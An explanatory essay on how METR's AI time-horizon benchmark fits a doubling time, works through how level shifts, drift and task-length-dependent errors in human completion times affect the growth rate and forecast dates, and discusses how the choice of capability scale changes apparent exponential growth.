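# Does criticism of an AI capability benchmark change the growth rate fitted to it?

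## What is fitted when AI capability is said to grow exponentially?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Researchers run the same benchmark on models from different years to get a series of scores over time. Forecasters then fit a curve to those scores to estimate how fast AI is improving and when it will reach a level they care about. The curve is often an exponential, so the measured quantity grows by the same factor over equal periods, and the growth rate can be given as a single number, the doubling time.

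The best-known series of this kind comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed measuring a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length is the working time a skilled person needs for the same task. They found that this measure, which they called the time horizon, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In his critical essay *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin notes that the AI Futures Project, which produced the *AI 2027* scenario, called the measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

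Critics object that the tasks are unlike real work and that the human completion times come from a small and unusual group of people. Defenders often reply that such errors shift the whole curve up or down without changing its growth rate. Judging that reply requires knowing how METR estimates a doubling time from passes and failures on the tasks.

### The tasks and their lengths

METR runs every model on a task suite, a fixed set of tasks that a computer program can score. The first suite held 170 tasks. Of these, 66 were "software atomic actions", single steps that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four files. Another 97 came from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take a person from one minute to 30 hours. The last seven, each eight hours long, came from RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering problems in machine learning.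 One task of about an hour is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules only from example files. An eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times as fast.

The length of a task is the time a human takes to complete it. For 148 tasks, METR timed paid professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and took the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts (the average of their logarithms, converted back into a time). The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 other tasks.

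In January METR (2026) moved to a second version of the suite, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks. It added 73 tasks from HCAST, removed 15 and revised 53. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. In March 2026 METR counted 66 short actions, 157 HCAST tasks and five RE-Bench tasks in the new suite, none longer than 30 hours.

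### From passes and failures to a time horizon

Each model attempts each task several times, about eight in the original study. Every attempt ends as a pass or a failure. Where a task has a continuous score, METR sets a pass mark that represents human performance. It then fits a success curve to each model separately:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the time a human takes to complete a task, and p is the probability that the model completes it. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability and gives one half at zero. METR estimates h and β for each model. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model has an even chance of success. β is the steepness of the curve, so a larger β means that p decreases faster as tasks get longer.

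With natural logarithms, the same formula becomes p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), so p depends on a task's length only through its ratio to the horizon. METR estimates h and β by finding the values that make the observed passes and failures most probable. Some tasks belong to families of similar tasks, so METR divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size.

An invented model, B, passes eight of ten attempts at a task that takes people 8 minutes, five of ten at a 32-minute task and two of ten at a 128-minute task. A curve with h = 32 minutes and β = 1 fits these results exactly, since 1/(1 + 8/32) is 0.8 and 1/(1 + 128/32) is 0.2. The same curve gives an 80% horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is 8 minutes here. If β were 2 and h still 32, the curve would be steeper and the 80% horizon would be 16 minutes.

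The horizon h measures task length by the time people take. Models usually finish tasks much faster, so h is not how long an AI can work unattended. Nor does it mean that a model has an even chance of success on every task of that length. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page of current estimates, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the first suite. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at around a third, always failed at around a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

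The formula also builds in the assumption that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of its human completion time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and refitted the curves for 26 AIs on 228 tasks, estimating from the data how human time converts into difficulty. They found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes and rises almost linearly with the logarithm of time elsewhere. On their estimate, a model can go from a 3-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains on METR's scale.

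### From time horizons to a doubling time

The success curves leave METR with one horizon per model. It then plots the logarithm of the horizon against the date on which the developer announced the model, and draws a straight line through the points by ordinary least squares, the method that minimises the sum of the squared vertical distances between points and line:

log h = a + g × (release date)

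The constant a sets the height of the line and g is its slope. With logarithms to base 2 and dates in years, g is the growth rate in doublings per year, and the doubling time is 1/g years. A straight line on this logarithmic plot is an exponential curve on an ordinary one, so "exponential" here means only that the logarithm of one particular measure has risen by about the same amount each year.

Adding two more invented models, A and C, gives a trend simple enough to calculate by hand. Each behaves like B, but over its own range of task lengths.

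| Model | Release | Task lengths at which it passes 8, 5 and 2 of 10 attempts | 50% horizon | log₂ of horizon in minutes | Height of fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | January 2023 | 1, 4 and 16 min | 4 min | 2 | 5 min |
| B | January 2024 | 8, 32 and 128 min | 32 min | 5 | 20 min |
| C | January 2025 | 16, 64 and 256 min | 64 min | 6 | 81 min |

With three equally spaced dates, the least-squares slope is half the difference between the last logarithm and the first. Here that is (6 − 2)/2 = 2 doublings a year, or a doubling time of six months. The line runs above A and C and below B, because B did better than steady growth from A to C would give.

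Kwa and colleagues did the same with 12 frontier models, the most capable of their day. The horizons ranged from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. The fitted doubling time is 207 days, which is about 1.8 doublings or a 3.4-fold increase each year. Its 95% confidence interval is 166 to 240 days, which they calculated by resampling the task families, tasks and attempts 10,000 times and repeating the fit on each sample. An exponential fitted the horizons much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did.

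### Level, growth rate and crossing date

Readers draw different kinds of conclusion from the fitted line, and an error can ruin one while doing little harm to another.

The level is the height of the line at a given date. It is relevant to what AI can do now, and METR can estimate it only roughly. On the first suite, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. Thomas Kwa, first author of the 2025 paper, wrote for METR in January 2026 that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. He added that the error bars for single models had historically been about a factor of two in each direction.

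The growth rate is the slope of the fitted line. It measures how fast the horizon rises, not what any model can do today. A model with a 4-minute horizon and one with a 4-hour horizon could lie on two lines with the same slope.

The crossing date is the date at which the extended line reaches some chosen threshold. It depends on both of the other quantities:

crossing date = start date + (log₂ of threshold − log₂ of level at the start date) / growth rate

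Suppose the threshold is 167 hours, roughly one month of human work. In the invented example, the fitted line is at 81 minutes in January 2025, almost exactly seven doublings below the threshold. At two doublings a year, it reaches the threshold three and a half years later, in mid-2028. If every horizon were half as long, it would get there six months later. If the growth rate were half as large, it would take seven years. A forecaster who wants a date therefore has good reason to worry more about the slope than about the length of the horizons.

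Kwa and colleagues chose the same one-month threshold, partly because new employees start to generate value after about a month. Their central estimate was that AI would cross it in mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. The interval excludes possible changes in the trend and doubt about whether the tasks resemble real work, which they say account for most of their uncertainty.

Other forecasters also use this method. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of how coding agents affect the software business, extends the line to horizons of a working day, week, month and year (8, 40, 167 and 2,000 hours). Its uncertainty bands come from resampling the models, so they show how much the projected dates depend on which models are in the data, but not how much they depend on the choice of tasks. It also omits every model with a 50% horizon above 16 hours because of the present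 state of METR's series.

### The series at the end of 2026

In METR's January 2026 table for the 228-task suite, the original GPT-4 of 2023 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 had one of 320 minutes. METR had not rerun the models from before 2023. It joined their old estimates to the new ones and got a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period, the same as on the old suite, though the doubling time was shorter for recent years alone.

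In March METR corrected a mistake in the success-curve fit. A penalty term had made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing it cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected older ones less. After the correction, Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest horizon, just under 12 hours. By then the strongest models were passing most of the long tasks, and METR reported that its results were becoming more sensitive to analysis choices. On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on the current suite.

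METR's next large update came on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, present new evaluations that bear on the automation of AI research, and the full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Relaying a report in MIT Technology Review, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a new version of the plot with far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, on this account, but models do worse where the work calls for judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, for instance, and its staff found none of the designs useful. (The article gives the original plot a doubling time of four months. The 2025 paper's figure was seven.)

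### The claim that errors spare the growth rate

People who defend the trend against measurement error make different claims. The best-known remark is in the caption to Kwa and colleagues' main graph, which says that "even if the absolute measurements are off by a factor of 10", the trend still predicts that in under a decade AI agents will do a large fraction of the software tasks that now take people days or weeks. This is a claim about when AI will reach a given level, and it assumes that the fitted growth rate is correct. A factor of 10 is 3.3 doublings, so at seven months per doubling the error would move the date by a little under two years, which a forecast as loose as "under a decade" can allow for.

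The paper also gives a reason for trusting the slope. Tasks that take humans the same time vary widely in how hard they are for models. If METR picks easy ones, every model's horizon comes out too long, and if it picks hard ones, every horizon comes out too short. The errors in different models' horizons are therefore correlated, which the paper gives as grounds for being "more confident in the slope" than in any one horizon. The argument is sound, but it covers only chance error in the selection of tasks, not bias in the human completion times.

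In a January 2026 post for METR, Kwa wrote that the most important numbers to estimate were the slope of the long-run trend and the date when the time horizon reaches one month, "not the exact time horizon of any particular model". He thought it mattered little whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds. He argued that because the task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, even an error that grew with task length would not change the doubling time much. But he also reported a concern from his colleague Tom Cunningham that, because most of the long tasks have only estimated times, a systematic error in those estimates could mislead METR about how much progress sped up in 2025.

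The claim is blunter in public argument. Witkin reports that readers of an earlier version of his essay repeatedly told him that the human times may be bad but are "all compromised in the same way", so at worst the errors change the scale of the vertical axis but not the speed of progress. A commenter on the published version made the same point, accepting much of the criticism but calling the exact parameters of the curve "close to irrelevant" if the growth really is exponential. Witkin disagrees because he thinks the errors in the human times differ between short and long tasks.

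The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) has since quantified the claim in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carrying the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error as large as the typical difference in speed between people shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler notes that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, a bias that might change the doubling time but could not be tested with the available data.

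In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compares METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google and finds a very large gap. But he grants that under exponential growth a hundredfold difference is "only 7 doublings". His case against the forecasts therefore also depends on slower growth in real work, which he argues for separately.

The blunt version of the claim requires a level shift, an error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor. The alternative is drift, an error whose proportional size changes with the model's release date. Witkin and the readers who answered him could agree that a pure level shift leaves the slope unchanged, but they disagree about whether the errors in METR's data have that form.

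## Which measurement errors leave the growth rate unchanged?

Suppose that every model has a true horizon, the value METR would find if its timing and scoring were free of error. The measured horizon is longer or shorter than the true one by some factor. On a logarithmic scale a factor becomes an amount to add, so

log₂(measured horizon) = log₂(true horizon) + e

where e is the error in doublings. A horizon measured at twice its true length has e = 1, and one measured at half its true length has e = −1.

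The slope of a least-squares line equals the covariance between the plotted quantity and the release date, divided by the variance of the release dates. Covariances add, so the error contributes a term of its own:

measured growth rate = true growth rate + Cov(date, e) / Var(date)

The added term is the slope of a line fitted to the errors alone against release date. Errors therefore change the growth rate only if they tend to rise or fall with release date, and their average size does not matter. The equation is exact for any set of models, even if their true horizons do not lie on a straight line. In that case, "true growth rate" means the slope of the line fitted to the true horizons.

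A measurement error changes the growth rate more the further the model's release date is from the average. The table shows several errors applied to the invented models A, B and C, released in January 2023, 2024 and 2025.

| Error | Measured horizons of A, B and C (minutes) | Growth rate (doublings a year) | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 32, 64 | 2.00 | 6.0 |
| Every horizon twice too long | 8, 64, 128 | 2.00 | 6.0 |
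| B alone twice too long | 4, 64, 64 | 2.00 | 6.0 |
| C alone twice too long | 4, 32, 128 | 2.50 | 4.8 |
| No overstatement in 2023, then doubling every year | 4, 64, 256 | 3.00 | 4.0 |
| 4 minutes added to every horizon | 8, 36, 68 | 1.54 | 7.8 |
| Every horizon, in minutes, raised to the power 1.25 | 5.7, 76, 181 | 2.50 | 4.8 |

B lies exactly at the average date, so an error in its horizon shifts the whole line slightly without changing its slope. Errors in the oldest and newest models' horizons do change the slope. Kwa wrote for METR that it hardly matters whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds, a gap of 2.6 doublings. With 12 models spread evenly over six years, raising the earliest model's horizon by 2.6 doublings lowers the slope by 0.18 doublings a year, about a tenth of the growth rate METR measured. The effect is somewhat larger in METR's own series, where GPT-2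 lies years before most of the other models. Kwa's remark is about right for the long-run trend, although the effect is not negligible.

### Constant factors and chance errors

If METR recorded every human completion time as c times its true value, every horizon would be too long by the same factor. The success curve depends only on the ratio of task length to horizon, so multiplying both by c changes neither the quality of the fit nor the steepness of the curve. Each model's log₂ horizon then has the same error, log₂ c. A constant error has zero covariance with release date, so it shifts the level of the trend without changing the growth rate, whether c is 1.1 or 100.

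Some of METR's choices change every horizon by nearly the same factor. According to METR, an ordinary average of people's completion times would be about 25% longer than the geometric mean it uses. If that gap is the same for short and long tasks, switching to the ordinary average would lengthen every horizon by 0.32 doublings and leave the growth rate unchanged.

Chance errors differ from model to model, but without any tendency to rise or fall over time. They do not bias the slope, though in any one set of models they will tilt it somewhat by luck. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the fitted slope is

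SD(slope) = SD(e) / √(sum of squared distances from the average date)

If each horizon has a typical chance error of one doubling, the fitted slope for 12 models spread evenly over six years has a standard deviation of 0.15 doublings a year, which is small compared with a measured rate of about 1.8. For seven models spread evenly over two years, the standard deviation is 0.57. Kwa and colleagues had seven frontier models for 2024 and 2025, so they put little confidence in the faster trend they found for those years.

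By contrast, chance error in the explanatory variable, the one on the horizontal axis, pulls the slope towards zero under the usual assumptions. Hausman (2001), in *Mismeasured Variables in Econometric Analysis*, calls this effect the "Iron law of econometrics". In METR's trend fit, the explanatory variable is the release date, which is public. Even if the dates had a typical error of three months, the growth rate in the 12-model example would shrink by less than 2%.

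Human completion times are noisy, and they are the explanatory variable in the success curves, so by Hausman's rule the noise makes the curves too shallow. To test whether it also changes the forecast, Kwa and colleagues multiplied every task's time by a random factor, drawn from the spread of times that people had recorded, and recalculated the date of a one-month horizon. They repeated this 10,000 times. In a later post for METR, Kwa described the effect as minimal. One would expect this because task lengths differ by a factor of about 10,000, so an error of a factor of two or three on one task rarely makes a short task look like a long one.

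### Errors that grow with release date

Drift does change the growth rate. If the overstatement grows by the same factor each year, the errors lie on a straight line when plotted against date, and the slope of that line adds directly to the measured growth rate:

false growth = log₂(overstatement at the end / overstatement at the start) / years

Suppose METR's horizons were twice too long at the start of a four-year period and eight times too long at the end. The overstatement grew fourfold, which is two doublings in four years, or 0.5 a year. A measured doubling time of 7 months is 12/7 = 1.71 doublings a year. Subtracting 0.5 leaves 1.21, so the true doubling time would be 9.9 months. Over the four years, the measured horizon would have grown 116-fold and the true one 29-fold.

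An overstatement changes the slope only if its size changes over time. Estimates that were 100 times too long throughout would leave the slope unchanged. An overstatement that grew from 100 times to 400 times would have the same effect on the slope as one that grew from 2 times to 8 times, because both grew fourfold.

The longer the period, the more an overstatement must grow to produce the same error in the doubling time. If the true doubling time is 14 months but the measured one is 7, drift supplies half of the measured growth, or 0.86 doublings a year. The overstatement would then have to grow 1.8-fold over one year, 3.3-fold over two years, and 35-fold over six. Doubting METR's whole series since 2019 therefore requires evidence of far more total drift than doubting only the recent acceleration.

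The error can also jump, for instance when METR or the developers change their methods. If the overstatement jumped from a factor of 2 to a factor of 8 halfway through the four years, it would add 0.75 doublings a year to the slope fitted to evenly spread models. That is more than the 0.5 from steady drift, because every model in the later half has the full error. If the jump affected only the last sixth of the models, it would add 0.42.

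Kwa notes for METR that developers train their models extensively on tasks that a program can grade, the kind METR uses. This training is one way the overstatement could have grown. It is equally possible that the measurements became stricter for newer models, in which case true growth would be faster than measured growth.

Economists had a similar dispute over US labour productivity, which grew by 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004 but only 1.3% a year from 2005 to 2015. Some commentators attributed part of the slowdown to official output figures missing much of the value of smartphones, social networks and other cheap or free digital products. Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016), in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?*, pointed out that output figures had missed value in the 1990s too, so mismeasurement could explain the slowdown only if it had become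 worse. They found considerable mismeasurement but no evidence that it had worsened. Their corrections made the slowdown in labour productivity slightly larger, because the US had produced more of the badly measured computer hardware in the earlier period. Syverson (2016), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown*, estimated that by 2015 the slowdown was costing $2.7 trillion of output a year. To explain all of it, new technology would have had to create that much unmeasured value on top of what was already unmeasured in 2004. By far the largest estimate in the literature was about a third of that amount. The economists were trying to explain a change in a growth rate, so a constant bias in growth cancelled out. For METR's series, a constant bias in the level cancels out of the growth rate, and a steady drift would cancel out of any acceleration.

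### Errors that depend on task length

An error in the human completion times may depend on how long the task is. Suppose the timing procedure records a task of true length t as t*, following a fixed rule. The horizon is itself a task length, so the same rule turns the true horizon h into a measured horizon h*, though only approximately where the rule makes the success curve no longer logistic. Newer models have longer horizons, so an error that depends only on task length still produces drift.

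A measurement error can add a fixed number of minutes to every task, such as 5 minutes for reading instructions. A 1-minute horizon is then measured as 6 minutes, while a 10-hour horizon is overstated by less than 1%. This makes the early part of the trend too high and too flat, so the fitted growth rate is too low. Once horizons reach several hours, the error is proportionally small, so the trend seems to speed up even if true growth is steady.

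Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 human attempts at METR's tasks and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. For the single-step actions, where the usual set-up would have added seconds or tens of seconds, METR built a separate web app that starts the clock only after the general instructions. This precaution was worthwhile, because adding 10 seconds to both GPT-2's horizon of 2 seconds and o3's of 110 minutes would reduce the number of doublings between them from 11.7 to 9.1.

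METR found the opposite case, in which estimates omit a fixed amount of time, when it applied its method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source software projects. The people who estimated its task times assumed an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code. Kwa and colleagues had contractors without that preparation attempt six of the tasks. Four came from the shortest category, which METR had put at 3.9 minutes based on the estimates, and took 33 minutes on average. Two came from a category put at 120 minutes, and took 132. The estimates were about eight times too low for the short tasks and nearly right for the long ones.

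Older models have short horizons, so these estimates should make them look worse on SWE-bench Verified than on METR's own tasks, and METR's results have that pattern:

| Model | Horizon on METR's tasks (minutes) | Horizon on SWE-bench Verified (minutes) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.6 | 1.2 | 7.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 | 0.8 | 7.8 |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 1.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 18.2 | 5.9 | 3.1 |
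| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 29.0 | 16.9 | 1.7 |
| o1 | 39.2 | 51.2 | 0.8 |

A line fitted to these six models by release date gives a doubling time of about 155 days (2.4 doublings a year) on METR's tasks and 70 days (5.2 doublings a year) on SWE-bench Verified. The difference between the unrounded rates, nearly 2.9 doublings a year, exactly equals the rate at which the logarithm of the ratio falls, as the covariance formula requires. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a blog post that accompanied the paper, attributes the faster trend at least partly to the missing familiarisation time in a footnote. How much of the faster trend this explains cannot be determined from six timed tasks, because the two benchmarks also contain different work.

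The proportional error may instead change smoothly with task length. A convenient form is t* = c·t^k, where c and k are constants. Taking logarithms gives log t* = log c + k log t, and METR's success curve becomes

p = σ(β(log h − log t)) = σ((β/k)(log h* − log t*)), with h* = c·h^k

The logarithm of the measured horizon is therefore log c + k log h. The constant c affects only the level, while k multiplies the growth rate and divides the doubling time. With k = 1.25, a true doubling time of 8.75 months would be measured as 7 months.

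The models' results do not reveal this error. The new success curve, with steepness β/k in place of β, fits the passes and failures exactly as well as the old one, and the horizons lie just as close to a straight line. Even a very good log-linear fit is therefore no evidence that k equals 1, which only better human times can show.

Still, k is close to 1 unless the error differs greatly between short and long tasks. METR's recorded task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, or 13.3 doublings. If the longest tasks were overstated by twice the factor that the shortest were, the true lengths would span 12.3 doublings. The measured growth rate would then be 13.3/12.3 = 1.08 times the true one, so if the measured doubling time were 7 months, the true one would be 7.6 months. If the longest tasks were overstated by ten times the factor, the true doubling time would be 9.3 months. This is the arithmetic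 behind Kwa's claim about such errors.

The growth rate is less protected from such errors over a narrower range. Suppose the overstatement doubles between recorded lengths of 1 hour and 16 hours. The four doublings in recorded length are then only three in true length, so models whose horizons climb through that range seem to improve a third faster than they do. Cunningham's worry about the estimated times of METR's long tasks concerns a range like this. The error could also run the other way, since Kwa and colleagues suspect their times for long tasks are too short, which would put k below 1.

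### The effect on forecast dates

If the measured level is too high by a factor of c, the trend needs another log₂ c doublings to reach a threshold, so the crossing date is log₂ c doubling times later. For a factor of 10, that is about 23 months at a doubling time of 7 months, which agrees with the "around 2 years" in METR's post, and about 13 months at a doubling time of 4 months. METR explains in the post that level errors matter so little to the date because the trend is steep. This reassurance therefore depends on the growth rate being right. If the doubling time were really 12 months, a factor of 10 would delay the crossing by more than three years.

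An error in the doubling time applies to every doubling. There are 7.4 doublings between 1 hour and 167 hours, so if the doubling time is one month longer, reaching 167 hours takes 7.4 months longer.

| Doubling time (months) | Time from 1 hour to 167 hours (months) | Extra delay if the level is 10 times too high (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22 | 10 |
| 4 | 30 | 13 |
| 7 | 52 | 23 |
| 9.9 | 73 | 33 |
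| 12 | 89 | 40 |

METR wrote in 2025 that it was fairly confident of a growth rate between 1 and 4 doublings a year, the bottom and top rows of the table. Within that range, the crossing could take from under two years to more than seven. Kwa and colleagues give a similar comparison, starting from the 39-minute horizon of OpenAI's o1 and using a doubling time of 218 days. At that rate, a one-month horizon is eight doublings, or 4.8 years, away. Halving the starting horizon adds 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time adds 4.8.

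For tasks a little beyond what AI can do now, however, the level of the horizon deserves at least as much attention as its growth rate. If the horizon is 1 hour and the threshold is 4 hours, two doublings away, then doubling a 7-month doubling time adds 14 months to the forecast, while a tenfold error in the level adds 23. In general, a level error of factor c matters more than a doubling of the doubling time whenever the threshold is fewer than log₂ c doublings away.

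Drift delays a crossing relative to the forecast, both by distorting the slope and by leaving the latest horizon overstated. In the earlier example, the overstatement grew from 2 to 8 while the measured doubling time was 7 months. Suppose the fitted line now stands at 1 hour. If extended, it reaches 167 hours in 52 months. But the true level is 7.5 minutes, so 10.4 doublings remain instead of 7.4, and each takes 9.9 months. The crossing is therefore 103 months away, about twice as long as forecast.

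All of these delays assume that the threshold is in true hours but the horizons are not. If every recorded time is ten times too long and the threshold is a task that METR would record as 167 hours, the threshold and the level are both ten times too high. Their ratio is therefore unchanged, and so are the number of doublings left and the crossing date. The true length of the task at the threshold is then about 17 hours.

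A forecaster has to decide whose hours the threshold refers to. When Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors a few problems from METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. If the threshold is a month of a contractor's time, this gap doesn't change the date at which the trend crosses it. If the threshold is a month of an experienced employee's time, and the same gap applies to work of that length, the crossing comes 16 to 29 months later at a 7-month doubling time.

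But the gap probably shrinks for longer work. The contractors needed 69 to 93 minutes for problems that took the staff 5 minutes, and 113 minutes for one that took 20 (and that solution still needed changes). The extra time looks more like a fixed hour or more spent learning the code than a constant multiple. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* makes the same argument about long projects. The commenter guesses that already knowing the code saves a factor of 2 to 4 at most on a month-long task, so the delay would be about one doubling, or 7 months. The reasoning is right, because the crossing date depends on the gap at the threshold, not the gap on five-minute repairs.

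The same conversion works for any error that depends on task length alone. If t* = c·t^k, the measured growth rate is wrong by a factor of k, but converting the threshold by the same rule also multiplies the number of doublings left by k, so the crossing date comes out right. But the forecaster has to know the rule at 167 hours, and METR's suite has no task longer than 30 hours. No conversion of the threshold corrects the date if newer models' horizons are too long for a reason other than task length, such as training on similar tasks.

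## Does exponential growth depend on the scale chosen for capability?

Even without measurement error, an analyst has to choose a scale. METR plots human working time, but it could plot the share of tasks each model passes, or treat the logarithm of the time as the real measure of ability. The models would rank in the same order, but their progress might look linear or even slowing.

In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by how much one can change the numbers without changing what they record. Inches and centimetres, for example, are equally legitimate for recording a length. According to *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996), he concluded that one should use only statistics that come out the same on every legitimate version of the scale.

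An ordinal scale, such as mineral hardness, records only order, so any other numbers in the same order would serve as well. On an interval scale, such as Celsius or Fahrenheit, equal differences also represent equal amounts, but the zero is arbitrary, so converting from one to the other takes a multiplication and an addition. A ratio scale, such as length or working time, also has a true zero, so the only legitimate change is multiplication by a constant. *S. S. Stevens Revisited* reproduces Stevens's table, in which raw test scores are ordinal and percent variation, a measure of spread relative to the average, appears only under ratio scales.

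Temperatures of 10, 20, 40 and 80 °C seem to double at each step. In Fahrenheit they are 50, 68, 104 and 176, so each is less than twice the one before. The gaps between the readings double on both scales. On an interval scale such as Celsius, we can therefore claim that gains are doubling, but we need a ratio scale to give the quantity itself a doubling time.

### One series on several scales

Suppose that five invented models, released a year apart, have time horizons of 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 minutes.

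| Scale | Jan 2021 | Jan 2022 | Jan 2023 | Jan 2024 | Jan 2025 | Apparent growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon in minutes | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | Doubles every 6 months |
| Horizon in seconds | 60 | 240 | 960 | 3,840 | 15,360 | Doubles every 6 months |
| Square root of minutes | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | Doubles every 12 months |
| log₂ of minutes | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | Rises by 2 a year |
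| Chance of passing a 16-minute task | 6% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 94% | Speeds up, then slows down |

As with errors in task times, multiplying every horizon by a constant doesn't change the growth rate, and raising every horizon to a power k keeps growth exponential but multiplies the growth rate by k. Taking the logarithm of every horizon makes growth linear, because each doubling then adds the same amount.

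The last row assumes a success curve with a steepness of 1, so the chance of success is h/(h + 16), where h is the horizon in minutes. The models keep their order, but the yearly gains are now 14, 30, 30 and 14 percentage points. Other order-preserving changes could turn the series into any pattern that rises every year. If a measure of capability is only ordinal, it can't show whether progress is steady, speeding up or slowing down.

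The proportional change in a growth rate depends less on the scale chosen for capability than the rate itself does. If the doubling time falls from 7 months to 4, the growth rate rises by a factor of 1.75. On the square-root scale, the doubling time falls from 14 months to 8, so the growth rate rises by the same factor.

### Redrawing a curve and fitting a new one

The invented horizons will reach 1,024 minutes in January 2026 if they keep doubling every six months. That threshold is 10 on the logarithmic scale, 32 on the square-root scale and 98.5% on the pass-chance scale. An analyst who converts both the curve and the threshold gets January 2026 on all three scales, because the conversion only relabels the vertical axis.

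Fitting a new straight line on each scale gives quite different dates:

| Scale of the straight-line fit | Threshold | Crossing date |
|---|---|---|
| log₂ of minutes | 10 | January 2026 |
| Square root of minutes | 32 | March 2030 |
| Minutes | 1,024 | October 2039 |
| Chance of passing a 16-minute task | 98.5% | January 2025 |

These lines are different forecasts from the same five models, so anyone extending the trend in a straight line must first choose a scale. Here the logarithmic scale is the obvious choice, because the points lie exactly on a line only on that scale. With a few noisy models, the choice can be much less clear.

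The scale also determines how much each model affects the fit. *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026) fits an S-shaped curve to METR's data by minimising squared errors in the horizon itself, not in its logarithm. A 50% error on a 4-hour horizon then counts 3,600 times as much as a 50% error on a 4-minute one, so the oldest models hardly affect the curve.

The word "exponential" is ambiguous for the same reason. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) takes the logarithm of METR's horizons so that it can compare several measures of progress. One of its candidate curves for the resulting values is an exponential. In hours, that curve is a double exponential, so its doubling time keeps getting shorter.

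### The Epoch Capabilities Index and time horizons

METR's series curves steeply upwards when the vertical axis is in hours. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI publishes, rises in something close to a straight line. The method behind it comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They give each model m a capability C, and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α:

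score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

This has the same form as METR's success curve, but METR bases a task's difficulty on how long humans take to complete it. Ho and colleagues instead estimate difficulties and capabilities together, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Nguyen and Fithian point out that doing without an outside unit lets Epoch combine many benchmarks but makes its index harder to interpret.

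The equation gives the same benchmark scores if one adds a constant to every C and D, or multiplies them all by a constant and divides every α by it. The zero and the unit are therefore conventions. The paper sets them by fixing one benchmark, WinoGrande, at difficulty 0 and slope 1, which puts GPT-5 at 2.65. Epoch AI later rescaled the index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The index is at best an interval scale, and a "10% rise in ECI" is meaningless because the percentage depends on the choice of zero.

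Ho and colleagues also compared their capability estimates with METR's horizons and found

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

with an R² of 0.85. For GPT-5 the formula gives about 3 hours, against METR's estimate of 2 hours 17 minutes. The most capable models had been gaining 0.55 units a year. On this formula, such a steady gain multiplies the horizon by 7.6 each year, a doubling time of about four months. (The main text of the paper says five, but the calculation in its footnote gives four.)

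So the straight line and the steep curve may describe the same progress. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, calls the two graphs "essentially the same picture with a transformed y-axis". An R² of 0.85 is weaker support for this than it seems, since any two measures that rise steadily with release date will correlate. Still, the index predicted horizons better than most single benchmarks did. The median R² for the 18 with enough data was 0.62.

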